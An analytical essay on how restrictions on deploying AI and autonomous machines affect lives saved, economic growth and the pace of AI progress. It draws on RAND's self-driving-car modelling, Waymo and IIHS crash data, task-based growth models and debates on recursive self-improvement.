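RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) estimates how many American lives self-driving cars would save by 2070 under different release dates. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of driving after 40 years, saving about 1.1 million lives. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect, they would save 580,000. People would adopt the better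 cars faster, but not fast enough to make up for the 20-year delay.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the cars improve and how many people buy them. Early release saved more lives in most scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term, though in some the long-term advantage was negligible.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve by driving a lot. If developers could perfect the software in simulators and small trials, regulators wouldn't have to wait as long for a better car. Waymo's experience gives this some support. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, less than a hundredth of 1% of what Americans drive in a year. Over that distance, by its own figures, it had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Kalra and Groves counted a car as nearly perfect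 when it was 75% or 90% safer. The comparison is imperfect, because they modelled deaths rather than injury crashes, and Waymo drives in a limited set of places. But Waymo seems to have come close to the 90% threshold without first selling millions of mediocre cars.

A rule that allows a few thousand cars but forbids mass sales might therefore slow learning only a little. It would still lead to avoidable deaths if the cars were already safer than human drivers and the limit kept people from using them.

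There is also a practical problem with releasing cars that are 10% safer. Regulators would have to recognise them, and measuring a death rate to within even 20% takes billions of miles. A regulator aiming for cars slightly better than people could easily approve some that are slightly worse. RAND acknowledges that no accepted test exists. Kalra also warned that a crash by even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stops the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between the two policies. (Her husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, which RAND disclosed.)

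### How safe are the robotaxis now?

Kalra and Groves had to assume how safe the cars would be, but crash records now exist for one large fleet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation backed by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

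Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. While driving themselves, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the type studied, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Human drivers would have had roughly 200 over the same distance.

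Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times as many miles. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages, and some are approximate.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a collision at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
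| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and lists them so that others can check its work. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where its advantage is smallest. In some of these, a human driver presumably ran into the back of a Waymo, which better software can only partly prevent.

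The crash figure for human drivers is less certain. Waymo must report even minor contact, while people often don't report crashes to the police. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure accordingly. Without the correction, its advantage on injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The 32% is also a national estimate, so it may be wrong for the cities where Waymo operates.

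The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time. If the missing reports included three additional serious-injury crashes, the advantage would fall from 95% to about 90%.

Crash rates depend heavily on where cars drive. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and rates also differ between streets within a city. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the areas where its cars drive most, but it leaves out freeways, so its results can't show how safe the cars are at freeway speeds. The adjustment also can't fully account for the company's freedom to choose where it operates, or to suspend service in a storm when people still have to get home.

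Results from a single city can be unstable. Austin was the only one of the four cities where IIHS found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both could be right. IIHS counted less serious crashes, and it had few miles of data because its study period stopped at the end of 2024, before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public.

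Critics also object to using the average driver as the standard. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still unacceptable. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, many of them in old cars, whereas Waymo maintains a fleet of fairly new ones. A sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. The right comparison for estimating the harm from delay, though, is with whoever would otherwise have driven. On a Saturday night, that might be someone who has been drinking or a sober taxi driver.

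These problems could shrink Waymo's advantage considerably without removing it. The difference in injury crashes would disappear only if the human rate were more than five times too high. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison, since human drivers would be involved in about three over 271 million miles at the national rate.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how a delay would change the number of crashes. Suppose a rule delays a fleet for one year, and the fleet would have driven 100 million miles in that time. If its cars were as safe as Waymo reports and every ride replaced an ordinary car trip, the delay would cause about 310 extra injury crashes, 20 of them serious. If half the rides were new trips or replaced a train journey, it would cause about 120, 10 of them serious. But if every ride replaced a car trip and the cars crashed twice as often as people, the delay would prevent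 about 380 injury crashes, 21 of them serious.

A regulator can't assume that the next applicant will be like Waymo. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Waymo also outlasted competitors such as Uber, which sold its driverless-car unit, and Cruise, which GM stopped funding. If an authority had quickly approved every applicant, it would have allowed those companies' cars on the road too, probably with worse results than those in the table.

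### Harm from early release

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in December 2016 because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit, and Uber then moved test cars to Arizona. Uber obtained a Californian permit a few months later, so the permit rule alone would probably not have kept a car like the one that killed Herzberg off California's roads. A requirement to test whether the software recognised people outside crosswalks might have kept it off them.

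Cruise had all its California permits when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Waymo's cars have hit people too, and The Drive reported that one hit a child during a school drop-off. A single crash doesn't show that a car is more dangerous than a human driver, and the crashes that a review prevents leave no record.

Researchers have used statistics to look for the benefit of reviewing medical devices. High-risk heart devices that the FDA approved faster tend to have more adverse-event reports afterwards. The faster review may be the cause, but doctors may also use those devices more, which would produce more reports. Grennan and Town caution that such reports are a limited measure of device safety.

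Regulators can reduce both kinds of harm by letting a small fleet start early and watching it closely. A hundred cars driving around the clock would cover about 22 million miles a year. At the human rate in Waymo's data, they would have about 83 injury crashes a year, about five of them serious. If the cars were twice as dangerous as people, they would have about 40 injury crashes in the first three months instead of 20, and an authority with good data would probably notice. By then the fleet would have caused about 20 injury crashes that human drivers would have avoided, one of them serious.

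This only works if the authority knows how far the cars have driven as well as how often they crash. IIHS reports that the current federal system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion of driverless cars, and it had mileage for just one company. Until regulators require the other companies to report their mileage, releasing a small fleet early will expose the public to the risk without producing the evidence that would justify it.

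## How much would restricted deployment reduce economic growth from AI?

A rule that keeps one kind of machine off the market for a few years can ruin the machine's maker but barely affect the national economy. Rules would slow economic growth substantially only if they kept AI out of a large part of the economy, or out of work that the rest of the economy depends on.

### Housing, energy, transport and health

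In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argued that AI might transform daily life without raising productivity much, as he thought computers and the internet had already done. He couldn't imagine doing research without Google, yet American productivity growth had been dismal since a brief spurt ended in 2005. To explain this, he examined what limits each of four large industries.

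In housing, the main limit in big cities is local land-use policy. In energy, a company building a solar farm, pipeline or transmission line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years, and the federal government opposed cutting the crew of a cargo train by even one person. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what he called industry dysfunction. Better software removes none of these obstacles. He did expect AI to disrupt media, where nobody needs a permit to publish, but media makes up only about 2% of world output.

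Most of these obstacles are not safety rules for machines. A zoning board can forbid a block of flats whether people or robots would build it, so making learned controllers easier to certify would do little to get more housing built. The obstacles in transport are the most similar to the rules on driverless cars and trucks. Some of the examples are also dated. In June 2025, for instance, President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

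Dourado's comparison with computers may also mislead. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that a technology able to replace human labour widely could have a far larger effect than information technology did. A computer helps a nurse keep records, but a robot that could do most of a nurse's work would change the cost of running a hospital. But this argument assumes that hospitals would be allowed to use the robot, which is the point in dispute.

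The effect of restrictions is easier to assess by task than by industry, because rules usually bar machines from only some of an industry's tasks. Dourado acknowledges that digital tools have improved oil and gas exploration and turbine design, even though energy projects still wait years for permits. The tasks left open can include regulatory work, since AI can draft a permit application in an afternoon and objections to it just as quickly.

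### Can AI get round a slow regulator?

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts that laws and human habits limit what intelligence can achieve, and says regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight even though both technologies worked. But he expects AI to find ways around many limits over time. He thinks it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

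His view of clinical trials shows how this might happen. He argues that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes many patients. Better drugs would therefore get through trials faster under the same rules. The statistics support this argument, because doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it to roughly a quarter.

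The same mechanism is weaker for machine safety. A better robot is more likely to pass a test that requires a set number of hours without failure, but the test takes just as long because its length depends on the target failure rate. Better AI could still help by finding a design that needs no learned safety function.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They think this spread takes decades because people and organisations change slowly. They find it slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and note that many systems used for high-stakes predictions about people still use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

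They don't see this slowness as mainly a failure of regulation. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital would have been right to wait for better evidence, whether or not a rule required it. They also argue that regulation can speed adoption, as a US law did in 2000 by giving electronic signatures legal force. Approvals also became faster after the FDA published its criteria for stents, which fits this view.

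Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, said in a podcast by the research organisation Epoch AI that the gains from AI are modest as long as a person has to supervise it, because that person's time limits output. Once the AI can work alone, output can rise sharply. He was talking about lawyers and customer support, but the same applies to machines. The owner of ten driverless trucks saves no labour if a rule requires a person in each one, but needs only one worker instead of ten if a remote supervisor may look after them all. Rules about supervision can therefore affect the economy more than rules about how well a truck must brake.

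### What happens to output when some tasks stay closed

Erdil and Besiroglu offer a simple model for quantifying these arguments. They treat the economy as a large set of tasks that all contribute to output. A share f of the tasks cannot be cheaply automated. Machines supply as much work as anyone could want on the rest.

The reduction in growth depends on how well more of one task makes up for too little of another. In the model, the number ρ represents this, and it is negative when tasks are complements, as bricklaying and roofing are in building a house. The more negative ρ is, the less extra bricklaying helps when there aren't enough roofers.

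As an example with ρ = −1, suppose a product goes through ten stages, each of which takes an hour, and adding workers to a stage shortens it in proportion. Automation cuts nine of the stages to almost nothing, so the product takes one hour instead of ten and output is ten times as high. The workers from the nine automated stages then move to the tenth, which now has ten times as many people and takes six minutes. Output rises tenfold again, to 100 times the original.

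In symbols, output is

Y = A(∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

where I_i is the amount of input, such as labour, used on task i, and A is general productivity. Before automation, the total input I is spread evenly over all tasks, and output is AI. After automation, the automated tasks drop out of the sum, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The remaining share f of the tasks gets all the original input, so each has I/f. Output becomes

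Y = A(f × (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = AI × f^(1/ρ) × (1/f),

which is f^((1−ρ)/ρ) times what it was. The factor f^(1/ρ) comes from having unlimited work done on the automated tasks, and 1/f comes from moving workers to the tasks that are left.

If only rules keep tasks closed, f measures how much of the economy the rules close. The table gives output after automation as a multiple of output before. The columns where workers don't move omit the factor 1/f, which assumes that displaced workers produce nothing.

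| Share of tasks closed | ρ = −1, workers move | ρ = −1, workers don't move | ρ = −2, workers move | ρ = −2, workers don't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 16 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Taken literally, this calculation implies that rules closing half of all tasks to AI, instead of a tenth, would cut the gain from hundredfold to fourfold. That would still be a very large gain, equal to about 70 years of US growth at 2%.

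### How far to trust these numbers

The largest multiples assume unlimited machine work. If automated tasks get only ten times their original input, the hundredfold gain in the first row shrinks to tenfold, and if they get 100 times the input, it is about 53-fold. The assumption matters much less when half of all tasks are closed, because ten times the input already raises output 3.3-fold and further input cannot raise it more than fourfold. Under heavy restrictions, making AI more abundant would therefore add little to output.

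Erdil and Besiroglu point out that abundance was a long way off when they wrote. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Computing power has grown substantially since, but physical tasks also need robots, which have to be built.

Workers may not move to new jobs easily either. Garicano imagines AI providing free medical and legal services, so that a neurosurgeon has to become a plumber. The surgeon's training is of little use in the new job, and some displaced people could be out of work for years. Measured output might even fall for a time, because free services add nothing to GDP, although patients would be much better off. The rules could also make moving harder, because many of the tasks that the law reserves for people require a licence, and a displaced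 worker may have to spend years qualifying before helping to relieve the bottleneck.

The right value of ρ is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu take theirs from studies of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour, which suggest a range from about −1.2 to −0.14. On that evidence, ρ = −2 overstates the bottlenecks. But those studies measure substitution between capital and labour, while ρ describes substitution between tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the two differ once firms can choose which tasks to automate. A firm facing higher wages can automate a task, which makes capital look like a good substitute for labour even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The studies may therefore understate how much a closed task holds back the rest.

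Nobody has a good estimate of f, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge, and they see no obvious reason within their argument why it should be below 25%. Treating f as the share of tasks closed to AI by rules also assumes that AI can do everything else cheaply. In practice, tasks also stay with people because robots are too clumsy, customers prefer a person, or the machine costs more than the worker. Machine-safety rules account for only part of f, probably a small part, since cost and unfinished technology have often been the last obstacles to automating tractors, trucks and chemical plants.

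Removing a rule would therefore raise output far more in an economy where AI can already do almost everything else. Suppose half of all tasks are closed, and machine-safety rules alone keep a tenth of all tasks closed. With ρ = −1, opening that tenth would raise the multiple from 4 to 6.25, an increase of 56%. If other tasks had opened until only a fifth of all tasks were closed, opening the same tenth would raise the multiple from 25 to 100, an increase of 300%.

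The model gives a much smaller loss for a single rule today. About 2 million Americans, or 1.2% of the labour force, drive heavy trucks. If a rule required human drivers in all of those trucks and nothing else in the economy changed, the loss at ρ = −1 would be about 2.4% of output. This estimate is too high because driverless trucks would cost money to build and run, and because using the share of workers ignores the part of output that comes from capital. It also leaves out crashes, which could raise or lower the figure.

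### A lower level or a later date

The loss also depends on whether a rule keeps machines out permanently or only delays them. Economists distinguish a level effect, which raises output once, from a growth effect, which makes output grow faster for a long time. The multiples in the table are level effects. They produce fast growth only while the economy is moving to the new level, and that growth is faster if the move takes less time.

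Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. A hundredfold increase in output would mean growth of about 58% a year over ten years or 17% over thirty, on top of ordinary growth. A fourfold increase would add about 15% a year over ten years or 5% over thirty. Rules that spread automation over decades could therefore prevent explosive growth without changing the economy's eventual size.

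Suppose AI would raise output fourfold over 20 years, at a steady 7.2% a year, and rules delay the whole process by three years. During most of the transition, output is about 19% lower than it would have been. The gap closes when the economy reaches the new level, three years late. The total loss is three years of the final gain. Since that gain is three times today's output, the loss equals nine years of today's output, without discounting future losses.

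If a permanent rule held output at 3.25 times today's level instead of 4, the annual loss would be three-quarters of today's output. The total loss would exceed that of the three-year delay after 12 years and keep rising.

For heavy trucks, by contrast, a three-year delay would cost at most about 7% of one year's output. That loss would have to be weighed against any evidence regulators collected during the delay.

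Reviews and missing standards mostly cause delay. Rules that require a human to operate or supervise the machine are more like a permanent ban on autonomous machines, because testing cannot satisfy them. California's tractor rule is one example. If the machines are otherwise ready, such a rule does more economic harm the longer it lasts. Whether governments would keep these rules as the losses grew is a political question. Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation may delay the effects of AI but is unlikely to hold growth to historical rates for several decades.

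The order in which tasks open also matters, because the later ones add more to output. At ρ = −1, automating the first tenth of all tasks raises output by 23%, whereas reducing the share of tasks closed to automation from 20% to 10% quadruples it. If the most strictly regulated tasks are also the last to open, as seems likely for surgery or flying an airliner, even a modest delay at that stage would postpone the largest gains.

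### Economists who expect weak links

The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that Americans now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desktops as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He thinks AI could speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

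Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports one of his illustrations. GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which supplies about half of the economy's inputs. In the task model, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output if workers are free to move, whatever the value of ρ. The model gives a 19% gain if workers don't move and ρ is about −4. Jones's illustration therefore implies stronger bottlenecks, less movement of workers, or both.

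Jones and Tonetti estimated how much productivity growth the US private business sector would have lost if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for any new task. They found that it would have lost 87% of its growth up to 2023. This is the most direct evidence that keeping machines out of new tasks reduces growth, since a very broad set of deployment rules would have the same effect on which tasks are automated. The estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks were automated in each year. It also assumes that no new tasks are automated, while real rules block only some of them.

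Their forecasts vary widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly, to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy could reach infinite income, but in the model this is the effect of removing the last weak link. As long as people still do even a few essential tasks, output can rise a great deal but not without limit. These numbers come from a draft and may change.

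Critics think the model is too pessimistic. In its fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30%, mainly because automation would come sooner. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), objects that the model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to focus it on the bottlenecks.

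Coey's objection works well for technical bottlenecks. If a warehouse can't automate because robots can't grasp soft objects, a better gripper would be very valuable, and many engineers will work on it. The objection is weaker for legal bottlenecks, because a better driverless tractor still breaks a rule that requires a person at the controls. Companies can spend money on lobbying or on designs that avoid the rule, but neither is as dependable as solving a technical problem.

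### Models that leave the rules out

None of these forecasts estimates how much the rules would reduce growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than people, without needing approval from any authority. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a detailed simulation of AI and the world economy, also omits the rules. It models how investment in computing power makes AI more capable, how more capable AI takes over tasks, and how the extra output funds more computing power. Its documentation lists restrictions on automating certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges, as a possible later addition.

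*GATE* can partly simulate restricted deployment. Users can raise the amount of computing power needed for full automation, which delays automation of the last tasks, much as a slow approval process would. This setting doesn't capture a permanent operator requirement, which would keep a task closed to automation however much computing power there was. Users can also choose whether displaced workers all find other work or all leave the labour force, the same two extremes as in the table.

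*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception are often harder for machines than reasoning. In the model, a physical task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task does too, or if an extra unit of the task becomes ever more valuable. People keep doing such work if automating it is impossible, or if it is possible but very expensive while computing power is limited.

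The two cases suggest how to add safety rules to such a model. A certification requirement raises the cost of automating a task and postpones the date when it is worth doing, so the model can treat that task as one of the expensive ones. A requirement for a human operator makes the cost infinite for as long as the rule lasts. Most pre-deployment rules for cars, robots and medical devices are of the first kind, which suggests that they harm the economy mainly by delaying automation. A model would still need to know which tasks each rule covers and how long it delays them. So far, researchers have measured this for only a few products, such as stents.

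## Would restricted deployment slow progress in AI itself?

A rule that keeps AI out of cars and hospitals lowers economic output, but AI research might continue anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this view in a September 2021 online discussion with Paul Christiano, a fellow AI safety researcher. They were debating an essay in which Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. If Christiano was right, people would see the economy speed up well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

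Yudkowsky expected little warning of that kind. In the transcript of his discussion with Christiano, he says that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it. He also thought regulation accounted for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology. In his example, a company might know how to build a true self-driving car, but the same technology would end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car for sale. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a dangerous AI can do harm without anyone's approval, whereas a government has to approve a self-driving car.

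Christiano replied that regulators would have to block many things in many places. AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and he thought the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. He also expected AI to speed up AI research gradually and companies to eventually invest trillions of dollars, so the change would at least show up in spending.

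Carl Shulman, another researcher, went through the American economy sector by sector in a follow-up discussion, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He said that manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, the law already permits robotic factories, and companies can build new ones wherever the rules suit them. Warehouses are lightly regulated, and the internal work of software companies is hardly regulated at all. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional can pass on a machine's advice to serve more people. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning, applied to the pandemic in early 2020, would have predicted that some country would let companies build vaccine factories well before approval and sell the product early. Shulman answered that medicines are among the most regulated tenth of the economy, and that regulators had still approved the vaccines unusually fast.

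Shulman's argument has held up better for cars. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, so regulators approved them while AI was still improving. Yudkowsky had conceded that this might happen within ten years. But he also said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would pick a relatively unregulated business such as Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Programming has since become one of the main things AI companies sell.

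How fast AI itself will improve depends on whether AI developers need the wider economy to use their products, so neither man's view of output is enough to predict it.

### Does AI research need the rest of the economy?

Ege Erdil, who helped build the task model of growth, and Matthew Barnett think restricted deployment would slow AI progress. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimate that research and development explains only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. They therefore expect companies to earn most of their money from AI that does ordinary work. They also doubt that AI could improve itself very far while the rest of the economy stayed the same. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on computers, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would soon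 have to wait to use them. Factories would have to make more chips, and AI could speed up that work only if the factories' owners deployed it there.

How soon the queue forms depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, where a value below 1 means the same as a negative ρ in the task model: the two inputs are complements. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, and researchers and computing power started with equal weight, then adding researchers without limit could raise research output to at most

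0.5^(σ/(σ−1)) = 0.5^(−2.33) ≈ 5 times

its original level. At σ = 0.9 the limit would be about 500 times, and at σ = 1 there would be no limit. A modest error in σ therefore separates a brief spurt from a runaway process, and the figure of 0.7 comes from factories.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that researchers can replace computing power fairly easily, and the other implied that they can't.

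Forethought, a research organisation, takes the possibility of a software-only acceleration more seriously. Its researchers Davidson and Houlden modelled what would happen if AI fully automated AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Their result depends on the initial boost to research, on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, and above all on the returns to research. If doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Both estimates assume that full automation has already happened, and they rest largely on judgement. In this scenario the important work happens in data centres, so safety rules for machines such as tractors and robot arms would not slow it.

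The two positions can be combined in one condition, adapted here from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI progress keeps accelerating without outside help if

c + y × b > 1.

The first term, c, is the strength of the loop inside the laboratory, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. The second term describes the loop through the economy. In it, y is how much income rises when AI improves, and b is how much AI improves when developers spend that income on computing power and data. All three are elasticities, which compare percentage changes. Rules on deployment reduce y but don't change c. If c exceeds 1, AI can therefore accelerate however strict those rules are, but if c is below 1, the rules could determine whether it accelerates.

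Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that c is still below 1. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. For the laboratory loop to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, which puts c at roughly 0.6. For illustration, if y × b were 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and rules that cut y by a fifth would bring it down to 1.

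The gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance because both figures are uncertain. The 15% depends on how much progress past research effort has produced, and estimates of that vary widely. Several studies find that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of what it was, while another finds that it falls to a tenth. If research effort produces twice as much progress as the calibration assumes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which AI has already passed. The 9% rests on reports of how much faster AI makes engineers, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

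Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain has been growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. People still choose most of the experiments and wait for them to finish, so that figure doesn't mean research is five times as fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though he expected this to be harder for the most capable models. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that AI can't yet automate AI research, but will claim that it can.

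Any acceleration could also be short. Suppose training a model involves two equal costs, and AI makes only one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls by about half, and further progress depends on reducing the other cost. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who worked on the model list several such bottlenecks. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

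In the model, something close to Yudkowsky's prediction could also happen even if regulation played no part. AI might become very good at tasks with answers that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster, but improve slowly at tasks like running a hotel. AI research would then accelerate without faster growth in output. Slow growth in output is therefore weak evidence that rules are holding AI back or that AI research is slow.

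### Data from deployed machines

Deployment could help AI research by producing data. But machines that need approval supply very little of the data used to train general models such as chatbots. Developers train these models mainly on text, code and pictures, and on exercises that a computer can mark. If California keeps driverless tractors out of its vineyards, a chatbot's developer loses almost no training data.

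Robot developers have a harder time getting training data, because the internet holds billions of pages of text but few recordings of the forces and joint movements involved in folding a shirt. More recordings help. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist reported that it had trained a model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, and the model's prediction error fell steadily as the data grew. This is the company's own account, and lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes more tasks.

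Training robots in a variety of places and with a variety of objects seems to matter more than training them for more hours. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues tested how well robots coped with rooms and objects that were not in their training data. Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of different training rooms and objects, which means that each doubling cut errors by about the same proportion. Extra demonstrations in the same room soon added little. If, for example, each doubling cut errors by 20%, robots trained in a tenth as many places would make about twice as many errors. A rule that confines robots to a few sites could therefore make them perform much worse in new places.

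But the researchers collected their demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which a person can carry into a kitchen to record how to pour a drink without a robot present. The EU's Machinery Regulation doesn't stop a worker from wearing a camera in a working warehouse, even though it may stop a developer from running an unapproved robot there.

Simulators are another substitute. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri et al., 2025) found that adding simulated data to real data improved performance on real manipulation tasks by an average of 38%. Simulation is even more useful for walking, because simulators reproduce falls more accurately than they reproduce crumpled shirts.

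Video of people is also becoming useful. In *EgoScale* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA and several universities trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video, labelled with the movements of the wearer's hands. Each doubling of the video reduced the model's error by a similar amount. A robot hand controlled by the model succeeded 54% more often on average than one whose model had not seen the video. But in December 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that human video helped its robots with new tasks only after the model had learned from a wide range of robot data. Video can therefore supplement robot data, but it probably can't replace it.

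Robots can learn from their own mistakes, which videos don't show. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence trained a model on its robots' attempts at tasks such as making espresso, and on corrections from people who took over when something went wrong. The company said this more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed some of the hardest tasks. Because this kind of data comes only from working robots, pre-deployment rules can directly slow this part of robot learning.

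The rules have to keep out most robots to have much effect, because even a small fleet can supply a good deal of experience, as Waymo's did. A robot developer can start with fenced areas, private factories and countries with lighter rules. But its data will then lack the situations the rules were meant to prevent, such as a child running up to the machine, and its robots will be least reliable in those situations. The rules could therefore delay robots that work among the public for longer than the approval process itself takes. This delay would affect general models only if robot data improved reasoning about the physical world in a way that video could not.

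### Income that pays for computing power

Developers spend much of their income on computing power, so a rule that closes a market could slow AI even when that market produces no useful data. A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose spending doubles every d months, and a rule permanently removes a share r of it. The remaining spending is (1 − r) times what it would have been, and it reaches any given level later by

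delay = d × log₂(1/(1 − r)).

For example, if spending doubles every 12 months and the rule removes 20% of it, the delay is 12 × log₂(1.25), or about 4 months. The table gives other illustrative cases. The first column assumes that spending grows as fast as the total supply of AI computing power, which doubles about every 7 months according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Share of spending lost | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 24 months |
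|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 months | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 20% | 2.3 months | 3.9 months | 7.7 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The delays are short because fast growth soon makes up for a fixed percentage loss, and they stay constant over time. A developer that loses 20% of its spending is about 4 months behind both this year and in five years, as long as the share doesn't change and spending keeps doubling at the same rate.

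The lost share is probably small for the leading laboratories in 2026. OpenAI earns its money mainly from ChatGPT subscriptions and selling its models to businesses. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and programming is an especially important use. Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising revenue. None of these products has to pass a machine-safety assessment before a customer can use it, so the lost share is likely to be closer to 5% than 20%, and may be lower. Tesla is more exposed because regulators decide where owners of its cars may use its driving software.

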